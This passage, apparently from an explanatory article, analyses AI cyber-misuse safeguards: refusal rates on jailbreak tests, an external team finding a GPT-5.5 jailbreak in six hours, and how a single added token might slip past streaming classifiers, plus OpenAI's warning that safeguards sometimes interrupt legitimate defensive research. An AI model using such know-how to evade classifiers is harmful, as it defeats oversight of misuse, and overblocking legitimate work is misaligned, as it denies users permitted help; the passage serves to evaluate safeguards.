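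On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These percentages measure only the language model's refusals, not the classifiers' performance. In the arithmetic above, lowering the compliance rate from 20% to 8.5% would reduce the share of successful requests from 4% to 1.7%, assuming independent failures. OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security research, but doesn't say how often.

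Results from outside tests can differ from a company's own figures. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, UK AISI took six hours of testing in April 2026 to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many requests.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a miss rate for a single added token. Bassani and Sanchez's 44.5% is a poor substitute, because the companies' classifiers differ in several ways from the guards in that test. Anthropic's classifier, for example, keeps checking while the model writes and stops the answer at the first flag. A token in the request would therefore have to keep the score below the threshold at every check.

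The companies have the weights, so they could measure the rate themselves. At the speed assumed earlier, an exhaustive search on 100 harmful requests would take about 36 hours. Checking whole answers as well would add time, but only the tokens that had already flipped the first verdict would need that check. A company could publish the rate without revealing the tokens.
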